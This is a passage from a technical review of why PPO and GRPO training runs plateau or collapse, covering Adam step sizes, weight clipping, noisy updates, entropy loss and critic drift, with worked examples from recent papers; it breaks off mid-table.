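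*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup closer to how current language models are trained. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then use reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on math problems, saved one checkpoint after 2 passes through the examples and another after 32, and trained both with GRPO. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

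| Starting checkpoint | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | +7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | +4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | +12.1 |

The checkpoint with 32 passes scored higher before GRPO but lower afterward, so a developer who picked the starting checkpoint by its score would have chosen the one that ended up worse. During GRPO, the 32-pass checkpoint had larger gradients than the other checkpoint, but its weights moved less.

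To repair the over-trained checkpoint, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the model from before fine-tuning. They then reset the small share of neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. The repair nearly halved the score at first, but after GRPO the repaired model did slightly better than the one trained for 2 passes. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so it accounts for most of the recovery.

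This shows that a language model can become harder to improve with reinforcement learning, and that changing its weights can reverse this. However, low exploration could explain much of the effect. Before GRPO, the over-trained model's entropy was 0.024, versus 0.184 for the other checkpoint, so it would often have produced nearly identical answers to the same prompt. GRPO learns little from such answers. The repair also made the model's outputs more varied, so the experiment doesn't separate restored plasticity from restored exploration.

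The damage in this experiment also occurred before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment does not show that a long GRPO run reduces plasticity, or that losing plasticity causes a late decline. To test both claims, researchers could measure capacity loss at regular intervals during a GRPO run that peaks and then falls, and check whether restoring plasticity prevents the fall with exploration held constant.

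## Do updates become too large or too noisy?

A policy can get worse even when its network can still learn. Each PPO cycle changes the weights using a limited sample of episodes. If the change is too large, or the sample is misleading, the new policy can be worse than the old one.

### How Adam can take an outsized step

The Adam optimizer, which most PPO programs use, keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages recent gradients. The other, v, averages their squares and is called the second-moment estimate. With the usual settings, each new gradient g changes them as follows:

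m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

Adam then moves the weight by the learning rate times m / √v. If the gradient stays the same for a long time, m / √v is 1, so the weight moves by one learning rate per step whether the gradient is 0.01 or 1.

The trouble comes when gradients suddenly grow. The average m mostly reflects the last 10 or so gradients, while v reflects the last 1,000 or so, so m catches up much faster. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what happens if the gradient has been constant for a long time and then becomes k times larger. After n of the larger gradients, the step, measured in learning rates, is

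(0.9ⁿ + k(1 − 0.9ⁿ)) / √(0.999ⁿ + k²(1 − 0.999ⁿ))

The table applies this formula to a gradient that jumps from 0.01 to 1, so k is 100.

| Moment | m | √v | Step, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1st large gradient | 0.11 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 12th | 0.72 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| 100th | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1,000th | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

After the long run of small gradients, v is very small, so Adam divides the large gradients by too small a number. Its updates peak at more than six times their normal size and are still three times normal after 100 steps. In PPO, gradients could jump like this whenever a new batch of data arrives, because the batch changes what the policy and the critic have to fit.

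*Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a workshop paper by Dohare, Lan and Mahmood, reported that PPO can collapse when trained for much longer than the runs its settings were tuned for. The paper proposed using the same decay rate for both averages. If both rates are 0.99, the first large gradient in the example raises m to 0.02 and √v to 0.10, so the step shrinks to 0.2 learning rates. The step can never exceed one learning rate, because an average can't be larger than the root of the average square when both use the same weighting.

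### How large are the jumps in practice?

Changing Adam's settings has helped in some long runs, but it has not reliably prevented a decline. In the changing-friction experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the simulated ant did much better with a specially tuned Adam than with the standard one, but it still got substantially worse after the first two changes in friction. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes a PPO agent, with both of Adam's decay rates set to 0.99, that learned a driving game very quickly and then quickly collapsed, although this is only an anecdote.

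Ellis and colleagues also tested equal decay rates on 55 Atari games and on Craftax-Classic, a survival game. They found no significant gain over standard Adam on either. But they trained for standard lengths and were looking for better overall performance, so their tests give little evidence about whether equal rates prevent a late collapse.

They also found that in Craftax-Classic, the overall size of the gradient rose by about 29% on average after each new batch of data, then fell below its starting level. If every weight's gradient rose by 29% and stayed there, the formula gives a peak step of only about 1.27 times the learning rate, so a typical new batch is unlikely to wreck a policy this way. Rare jumps could be much larger without showing up in the average.

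Many PPO programs also guard against such jumps in two ways. They shrink any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit, often 0.5, and add a small constant to √v so that Adam never divides by a number close to zero.

Ellis and colleagues proposed a different fix called Adam-Rel. Adam normally corrects m and v at the start of training, when both are still close to their initial value of zero. The correction depends on a step counter and fades as the count grows. Adam-Rel resets the counter to zero for each new batch but keeps m and v. In the example above, this reduces the first step after the jump to about 1.0 times the learning rate, down from 3.3 times. Adam-Rel beat standard Adam on 33 of the 55 Atari games and on Craftax-Classic.

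These gains don't show that large jumps were the problem. If the gradient doesn't jump, resetting the counter cuts the first step to about a third of its normal size and later steps to about 15%. Adam-Rel then works like a brief cut in the learning rate within each cycle, which could help for other reasons. Resetting the averages as well as the counter made PPO much worse, so the old gradients still contain useful information.

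### Limiting the size of the weights

Another way to restrain updates is to limit the weights themselves. Weight clipping, which is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios, resets any weight that leaves a fixed range to the nearest limit. This range is a multiple of the initial weights' range. For example, if a layer with 64 inputs starts with weights drawn from between −0.125 and 0.125, a multiple of 2 keeps them between −0.25 and 0.25 during training.

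*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* proves that clipping the weights also limits how steeply the network's output can change with its input, and how much one update can change the output. In the long robot runs where standard PPO declined, PPO with weight clipping kept improving. The size of the policy change in each update, which had grown under standard PPO, stayed small.

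This is good evidence that limiting weight growth can prevent the decline, but not that large updates caused it. Weight clipping also reduced the share of saturated neurons, whose outputs are so close to their maximum or minimum that they barely respond to new inputs. Saturated neurons learn slowly, so the benefit could come from preserved plasticity, smaller policy changes or both.

### Each PPO cycle as one noisy step

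The size of each gradient step matters less if the whole PPO cycle moves the policy too far. Beukman and colleagues treat each cycle as a single step of a simpler process that moves toward an optimum using noisy directions. The step size is how much the policy changes per cycle, and the noise is the difference between the direction estimated from the batch and the direction that would actually improve the expected return.

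They illustrate the idea by minimizing the sum of the squares of 50 numbers, where the best solution is zero for all of them. At every step they add random noise, with an overall size of 3, to the gradient. For a step size η, the solution does not settle at zero but hovers at a typical distance of

3 × √(η / (4(1 − η)))

With η = 0.9, progress stops at a distance of 4.5, and with η = 0.1, it stops at 0.5. A step size of 0.003 would eventually get much closer, but it is so slow that about 16% of the original distance remains after 300 steps.

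Averaging over four times as much data also helps, because it halves the noise and therefore halves the final distance at the same step size.

If PPO behaves the same way, performance can plateau while the policy is still changing a lot. Each cycle moves the policy past the optimum in a partly random direction, so checkpoints a few cycles apart may differ in quality. Beukman and colleagues tested this on a task with 512 generated robot bodies, using a PPO variant that clips changes relative to a running average of past policies instead of the latest one. An older average restricts policy changes more. With an average age of 8 gradient steps, performance leveled off early, although the gradients and policy changes stayed large. With an age of 4,096, learning was steady but slow. An age of 256 worked best in the time available.

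Their most informative test changed the restraint partway through training. They took a policy that had plateaued with an age of 16 and continued training it with an age of 256. It started improving immediately and ended up as good as policies that had used 256 throughout. A network that had lost its plasticity should not have recovered like this. When they switched a good policy from 256 to 16, its performance fell to the lower plateau, so larger steps alone were enough to make a good policy worse.

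Other tests agreed with the noisy-step account:

- Lowering Adam's learning rate did not make up for a weak restraint on the policy.
- More passes over each batch led to earlier plateaus when the restraint was weak.
- Larger batches made weak restraint much less harmful. This comparison counted cycles rather than time steps, so the runs with larger batches also used more data.

They also found that the best step size shrinks as the training budget grows. This could explain some disappointing long runs. A developer who tunes PPO for runs of 3 million steps will tend to choose fairly large policy changes, because they give fast early progress. In a run ten times as long, the same setting might keep the policy well below the level it could reach.

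### What more parallel environments change

PPO usually collects data from many copies of the environment at once. Adding copies gives each cycle more data, which makes the updates less noisy. Adding copies also reduces how much the policy changes per unit of data, because clipping keeps the policy near its old version until a larger batch is complete.

Beukman and colleagues recommend using the extra data to take more gradient steps, while keeping the learning rate and minibatch size the same. On a set of difficult robot tasks, an earlier team had instead enlarged the minibatches from 16,384 records to 98,304. Returning to 16,384 without changing any other setting made PPO perform much better.

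Beukman and colleagues did their trillion-step runs on 128 GPUs in Kinetix, the collection of physics puzzles. With the standard setup of about 2,000 copies, performance stagnated by about 5 billion steps and then began to fall, whereas the million-copy runs kept improving. For speed, the million-copy runs departed from the recommended recipe by also using larger minibatches and a higher learning rate. The result therefore supports the combination of changes, not the number of copies alone.

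The noisy-step account mainly explains plateaus. If the step size and the noise stay constant, the policy hovers at a roughly constant distance from the optimum instead of getting steadily worse. For a lasting decline, the steps or the noise would have to grow during training. The growing policy changes in the weight-clipping experiments fit this, but the decline could also have caused them. In Kinetix, more copies prevented a decline, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues also prevented one by capping the critic's weights and changing how the critic learns. We therefore can't infer a single cause from these results.

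Beukman and colleagues tested only tasks with frequent rewards. When rewards are rare, a policy might plateau because it never finds anything better, in which case smaller steps would not help.

### When training makes correct answers less likely

An update to a language model can be harmful because of which tokens it affects. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions using a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the results, perhaps searches again, and then answers. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and GRPO collapsed on all four within 300 training steps.

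GRPO should make correct answers more likely, but in these runs their likelihood stayed flat at first and then fell, a problem called likelihood displacement. In one typical run, it fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising, so tracking the likelihood would have revealed the problem about 60 steps before the reward did. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients became very large and the reward collapsed.

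Part of the cause is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are right, with an advantage of +1.73 each, and six are wrong, with −0.58 each. If all eight begin with the same good search query, the rewards and penalties for that query add up to zero. But if the wrong answers use a slightly different, equally good query, GRPO makes that query less likely. The network represents similar queries in similar ways, so the penalty can also make the queries in the right answers less likely.

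By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a right answer.

Low confidence makes the problem worse. The direct push on a token's score in the network's final layer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A penalty on a token with a probability of 0.1 pushes nine times as hard as the same penalty on a token with a probability of 0.9. As the model becomes less confident, penalties on wrong answers push harder, which can lower its confidence further.

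Deng and colleagues tested the effect of individual updates. At different points in training, they applied one GRPO update for a single question, measured how the likelihood of that question's correct answers changed, and restored the weights before moving to the next question. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions. This is strong evidence that the updates themselves were doing harm, although the sample came from only 50 questions.

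They then added a penalty for any drop in the likelihood of a query or answer from a response that had scored at least as high as its group's average. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200. A weak penalty delayed this to about step 220, and one 20 times stronger kept training stable for at least 500 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question sets was 0.480 with the penalty, compared with 0.350 for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse. Picking a good checkpoint therefore did not make up for the unstable training.

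The penalty also keeps the policy closer to its previous version. Deng and colleagues don't compare it with a similarly strong general limit on policy changes, so part of the benefit could come from making those changes smaller.

### Which part of clipping keeps GRPO stable?

In PPO and GRPO, the probability ratio r, also called the importance ratio, scales each token's gradient to correct for the answer having come from an older policy. It also determines when clipping sets the gradient to zero. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed each of these two functions separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, with two gradient steps per batch of answers.

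Removing the correction for old data made little difference, but removing clipping, which limits policy change, made training unstable.

The effect of removing clipping depended on the size of the updates. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 0.88 in Dr. GRPO and 2.65 in standard GRPO. Without clipping, Dr. GRPO stayed stable for all 300 steps and reached a reward of 0.73, versus 0.74 with clipping.

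More surprisingly, GRPO improved at first and later collapsed when the researchers took only one gradient step per batch. This is surprising because every update uses fresh answers from the current policy, which might seem the safest choice. However, r is then always exactly 1, so clipping never takes effect. Adding a weak penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent the collapse, though the researchers tried only one strength.

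Zhang and colleagues suggest that the danger comes from answers the model is already very confident about. They prove that changing an outcome's probability from p by a small amount δ changes the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

For a change of 0.005, this is 0.00005 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0013 at p = 0.99, 25 times as much. The method therefore skips any answer whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86. With this rule and no ratio, training stayed stable even with one gradient step per batch.

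Skipping the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit did not come from just training on fewer answers. Training also collapsed when the team skipped only the confident answers with positive advantages, which means those with negative advantages were harmful too. One explanation the team offers is that a failed answer contains many correct tokens, and penalizing all of them damages skills the model already has.

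That explanation resembles the one for the search agents, where GRPO penalized good queries when the final answer was wrong. But Deng and colleagues emphasize the damage from unlikely tokens, while Zhang and colleagues emphasize the damage from nearly certain ones. Both could be right for their own tasks. Neither team tested models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Mismatch between generating and training software

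Language-model training often uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently. The answers then come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, a discrepancy researchers call training-inference mismatch.

Small differences in token probabilities can compound over a long answer. If the training program gives each token a probability 0.1% higher than the generating program does, the two programs' probabilities for a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 2.7.

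Ordinary clipping may not detect a mismatch between the probabilities from the generating program and those from the training program. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard procedure recomputes the old policy's probabilities with the training program. The ratio r then compares two results from the same program, so it can be exactly 1 even though the generating program used different probabilities. Developers can weight each token by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, capping large values, or they can remove the mismatch by making both programs produce identical numbers.

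Some researchers blame mismatch for the collapse of GRPO. Deng and colleagues object that mismatch alone does not explain why PPO stays comparatively stable on the same kind of search task. The Countdown experiments also make the explanation doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO and their own method in the same software, and their method stayed stable without any correction for mismatch. Mismatch could still have contributed to GRPO's collapse, since their method skips the most sensitive updates and might therefore also tolerate small errors in the probabilities.

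## Does falling entropy cause the decline?

Entropy usually falls during PPO and GRPO training. A policy with very low entropy rarely tries alternatives, so it can't discover better ones. This explains why performance stops rising, but not why it gets worse. For language models, most of the evidence is about plateaus. For robots with continuous actions, there is good evidence that low entropy can make performance collapse. Performance can also collapse without low entropy, as in the Atari policies that ignored the state.

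### Why rewarding likely actions lowers entropy

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80. The network computes a score for each action, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on, one step changes an action's logit by

η × p × A

where η is the step size, p is the action's probability and A is its advantage. The change is proportional to p because the policy learns only from the actions it tries, and it tries likely actions more often.

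When only the most likely action earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7, and the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. With η = 1, one step raises the probability of the rewarded action from 0.70 to 0.76, and entropy falls to 0.70. When only the least likely action earns the reward, its probability rises from 0.10 to just 0.11, and entropy rises to 0.83.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general rule. For a small step, the change in entropy is approximately

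−η × Cov(log p, p × A)

Here Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. For the three-action policy, the rule gives −0.10 and +0.03, matching the changes above. Entropy therefore falls when the likely actions tend to be the good ones, as they usually are if a model already has some skill at a task. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy prompts.

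Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, worked out how each token in a sampled answer affects entropy:

| | Token was likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Answer had a positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Answer had a negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

These effects provably cancel out on average if a token's probability is unrelated to its advantage. Entropy falls because more likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. The fall also reinforces itself, because a policy with lower entropy samples fewer unlikely tokens and so gets fewer updates that could raise entropy again.

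### When all eight answers get the same reward

A GRPO group teaches the model nothing if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because every advantage is then zero.

If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a group is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that one answer is right | Share of groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
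| 19% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, use this formula to find the accuracy below which most groups provide no learning signal. The threshold is 8.3% for groups of eight answers and 4.2% for groups of sixteen, so doubling the group size only about halves it.

Low entropy makes these groups more common because the model gives nearly the same answer each time it tries a prompt. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 50%. If it is right half the time on every prompt, fewer than 1% of groups provide no learning signal. If it is right 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, 92% of groups provide none.

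Developers often filter out such prompts, as Cui and colleagues did. This keeps zero advantages out of the training batch, but the model still learns nothing from the prompts it always gets wrong.

A zero advantage doesn't push the policy in any direction, so these groups explain a plateau better than a decline. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay then erode the model's skills, but they did not test this.

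### What the entropy-performance curve shows

Cui and colleagues trained 11 language models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and programming problems. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They found that accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

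R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Suppose a is 20 and b is 60. The curve then gives an accuracy of 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1, and 40% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the ceiling that the model reaches when it has no entropy left.

The curve predicts well within a run. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Three training algorithms also produced the same curve for one model.

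However, the curve can't explain a late decline, because accuracy on the curve always rises as entropy falls. A good fit also doesn't show that entropy limits performance. In these runs, entropy fell and accuracy rose, both quickly at first and then slowly. A curve with two adjustable constants can often fit two such quantities even when neither affects the other.

To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change entropy and measure performance. Cui and colleagues kept entropy more than ten times as high as under GRPO, and the models scored better, although the fitted curve predicted lower scores at higher entropy. The curve therefore describes training without intervention, and its ceiling is not a fixed limit. Cui and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

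### Longer fine-tuning in two model families

Aphale and Liu tested whether low entropy before reinforcement learning predicts worse results afterward. They fine-tuned two programming models on 5,000 example solutions, saved checkpoints after 1 to 5.8 passes through the examples, and trained each checkpoint with 400 steps of GRPO. They repeated this with three random seeds.

They measured pass@1, the share of single answers that are right, and pass@10, the share of problems with at least one right answer in ten. The table shows the shortest and longest fine-tuning for each model.

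| Model and passes | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, 1 pass | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen 3B, 5.8 passes | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 1 pass | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 5.8 passes | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

Longer fine-tuning lowered entropy and raised pass@1 in both models. It also led to much worse results during GRPO for Qwen, but made little difference to those results for DeepSeek.

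The Qwen checkpoint with 5.8 passes got worse during GRPO. In one seed, its pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then partly recovered to 0.331 by step 400. Its pass@1 fell from 0.085 to 0.020 between steps 50 and 200, while the lowest entropy among five test prompts fell from 0.013 to 0.005. At a pass@1 of 0.020, 85% of groups provide no learning signal, according to the formula. DeepSeek started far above the 8.3% threshold, which could explain why it avoided this problem.

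This does not isolate entropy as the cause. DeepSeek was larger and more accurate from the start, and even its lowest entropy was higher than that of four of the five Qwen checkpoints. In the same Qwen seed, the checkpoint with 3.8 passes had higher entropy than those with 1.9 and 2.9 passes but did worse than both. The gap was also much smaller in a more thorough test with 128 answers per problem, where pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the Qwen checkpoint with 1 pass and 0.553 for the one with 5.8.

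Aphale and Liu also tried to raise the entropy of the 5.8-pass checkpoint with label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pass@1 before GRPO jumped to 0.600, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214, the worst result in the study. Label smoothing adds probability to nonsensical tokens as well as useful alternatives, so higher entropy does not necessarily improve exploration. They conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient for GRPO to work. This test used a single seed and supports only the claim that entropy is not sufficient.

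### The shrinking spread of a Gaussian policy

The evidence that falling entropy causes the decline is stronger for robots. A robot's policy usually samples torques from Gaussian distributions, whose entropy falls as their standard deviation, σ, shrinks.

A small σ also makes the policy more sensitive to each update. If an update shifts the center of the bell curve by 0.1, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.1² / (2σ²). This is 0.005 when σ is 1 and 0.5, or 100 times as large, when σ is 0.1.

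*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, gradients grow at least as fast as 1/σ and the curvature of PPO's objective grows at least as fast as 1/σ². High curvature means the gradient changes quickly as the weights change, so a step of the usual size can overshoot. The researchers checked this on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ to its starting value every 500 training rounds. Gradients and curvature changed with σ at about the predicted rates.

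They then used the simulated ant whose floor friction changes every 2 million steps, with 100 seeds. Under standard PPO, σ and the reward collapsed together. Two further experiments changed one side of this relationship at a time:

- **Smaller steps with a small σ.** The researchers let σ shrink as it had under standard PPO but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². The ant no longer collapsed, but its reward stagnated at a little over 2,000, versus about 4,000 for the better methods.
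- **A larger σ with standard PPO.** They copied the course of σ from a successful run that used a tuned Adam optimizer and a penalty on large weights. Standard PPO then did about as well as the successful method, without either of those changes.

The second experiment is strong evidence that the shrinking spread contributed to the collapse, because the researchers controlled σ directly. Together, the two experiments suggest that oversized steps caused the collapse and that too little exploration kept the ant from adapting to new floors. The researchers also claim that σ fully explains why several plasticity remedies work, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from one simulated robot, since two methods can produce equal rewards for different reasons. They also did not run these experiments with constant friction, where the collapse occurs without any change in the task.

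In another test, they locked one joint of a trained robot arm and continued training. Resetting σ to 1 at the start of this continued training helped the arm adapt much faster than entropy bonuses did. On a real arm with 50 target positions, the policy with the reset averaged a score of 0.045, while the others averaged about −0.01. This test used only one policy per method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

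### Ways to keep entropy up

The size of an entropy bonus depends on a coefficient that is hard to tune for language models. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not beat the other methods they tried.

Entropy can explode because the bonus rewards any spread of probability, whether or not the extra tokens make sense. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy could rise to 11.9, at which point the text would be random. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes failed runs of one search agent. In one run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. In another, entropy grew too high.

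Adjusting the entropy bonus during training can help. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, while a fixed bonus made entropy swing widely. Scores leveled off around that step with both methods but kept rising with an adaptive bonus.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2. This mainly helps unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one cycle before the clip takes effect, instead of 0.012. A token at 0.9 gains nothing, because its old limit of 1.08 was already above the maximum probability of 1.

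*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by examining which tokens the clip affected. The upper limit mostly blocked updates that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit mostly blocked updates that would have lowered it. Like any change to the clip limits, the remedy has no effect when training takes only one gradient step per batch. Cui and colleagues also found that the remedy became unstable later in training, when performance leveled off and then declined.

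**Restraining or rebalancing tokens.** A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues score each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. At the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method removes the gradient from a small random sample of high-scoring tokens, while KL-Cov penalizes changes in the probabilities of the highest-scoring ones. The table shows average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

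| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with higher clip limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Xu and colleagues balance the updates directly. They estimate how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy and add up the two totals, U for the increases and D for the decreases. They then multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ, where

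λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5. The increases grow from 1 to 1.5 and the decreases shrink from 3 to 1.5, so entropy should stay about the same. Xu and colleagues report that the method scores higher on math benchmarks than GRPO, an entropy bonus, a higher clip limit, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov. The method may slow learning where the model should become more certain, because it also weakens updates that raise the probability of correct tokens that are already likely.

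Luo and colleagues reduce the risk of overshooting by setting a target for entropy. Their method gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in successful answers while entropy is below the target, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. Training stayed stable for more than 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models.

None of these remedies guarantees stability. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a run with Clip-Cov in which the model solved 60.8% of a set of math problems at step 3,600 but only 0.2% 400 steps later. Its accuracy then stayed near zero. The model's responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Within most groups, every response then received the same reward, which helps explain why the model did not recover.

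### Cause, symptom or normal learning?

Some loss of entropy is a normal result of learning. If a problem has one right answer, a model that has mastered it should give that answer nearly every time. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of the math problems at the end, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Across the methods, the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy.

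*Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, counts falling entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. The developers then return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This rule avoids interrupting a run that is still improving. But the reward also stops rising when a model has learned all it can from its training problems, so the rule can't fully distinguish collapse from successful learning.

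Learning does not account for all of the fall in entropy, though. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the clip limits change entropy even when rewards are random, so there is nothing to learn. Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, compared GRPO runs at similar training scores and found that the runs that reused selected older answers reached low entropy later. Models can therefore reach similar scores with different amounts of entropy.

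Falling entropy can also be a symptom of something else that harms the policy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that taking more gradient steps per batch made entropy fall faster and generally lowered test scores. Extra steps also move the policy further from the one that produced the data, which could lower the scores even if falling entropy did no harm.

The best evidence that low entropy limits language models is that several remedies raised both entropy and scores. But these remedies also weaken updates to tokens the model is already confident about. Zhang and colleagues stopped a GRPO collapse by skipping confident answers, so the benefit may come partly from avoiding harmful updates. Low entropy is a likely cause of plateaus in language models, but its role in late declines is uncertain. The case is stronger for Gaussian policies, because controlling σ alone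 prevented a collapse.

### Fewer different answers or fewer right ones?

A model can lose diversity while its accuracy on a single attempt improves. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.30, and with 16 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@16 is nearly 1. After training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen and pass@16 has fallen, both to 0.50. Whether the model got worse depends on whether users need one answer or can check many.

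In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues found this pattern after training three models on grade-school math with GRPO. Average pass@1 rose, but in 15 of 18 comparisons the trained model did worse than the original on both pass@16 and pass@32. They also trained the models with evolution strategies, a method that tests many randomly altered copies of the weights and moves toward the better ones. This raised pass@1 less than GRPO did, but it raised average pass@16 and pass@32 as well. Rewarding right answers therefore does not have to reduce diversity.

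Lower entropy does not always mean a model can solve fewer problems. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, longer fine-tuning nearly halved Qwen's entropy before GRPO, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed between 0.897 and 0.932.

Reinforcement learning can also make the best answer rarer while the average reward rises. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1 point, 10% of the time. It gives the second-best answer, worth 0.9 points, 50% of the time, and each of 40 worthless answers 1% of the time. The best answer has the highest advantage, but the second-best is five times as likely, so its logit grows faster. After one policy-gradient step with η = 1, the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.58, while the probability of the best answer falls from 10% to 9.5%.

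*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) proves that training can make the best answer exponentially unlikely even while the average reward keeps rising. In the paper's constructed example, the original model finds the best answer within six attempts on average. Training then makes that answer so rare that the model almost never gets to learn from it, and learning stalls for a very long time.

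The proof covers basic policy-gradient training with exact gradients, so the result does not depend on noise or shared weights. A penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent the problem. Huang and colleagues show that certain methods avoid it by repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest policy, which allows a strong penalty without holding the model near its starting point. They constructed the case for the proof, so it shows that such a loss is possible but not how often it happens in practice.

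## What happens when the critic's estimates drift?

PPO's critic has to predict the returns of a policy that keeps changing, and it can fall behind. Value drift is growing error in the critic's estimates of the current policy's return. (The phrase can also mean a change in the values that a language model expresses, which is a separate subject.)

Errors in the critic can make PPO collapse, and several experiments link these errors to late declines. But PPO can also collapse while its critic still works well, and GRPO, which has no critic, can collapse too.

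### How a lagging critic misleads the policy

If the critic's estimates still lag behind the policy at the next update, the advantages are biased. The update then shifts the policy in a biased direction, which changes the returns the critic has to learn.

Suppose a robot comes to a fork and turns left or right with equal probability. An earlier version of the policy handled the left path well, but the current one often falls there. The critic still gives the left path its old value. To keep the numbers simple, the turn itself earns no reward and there is no discounting.

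| | Correct value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
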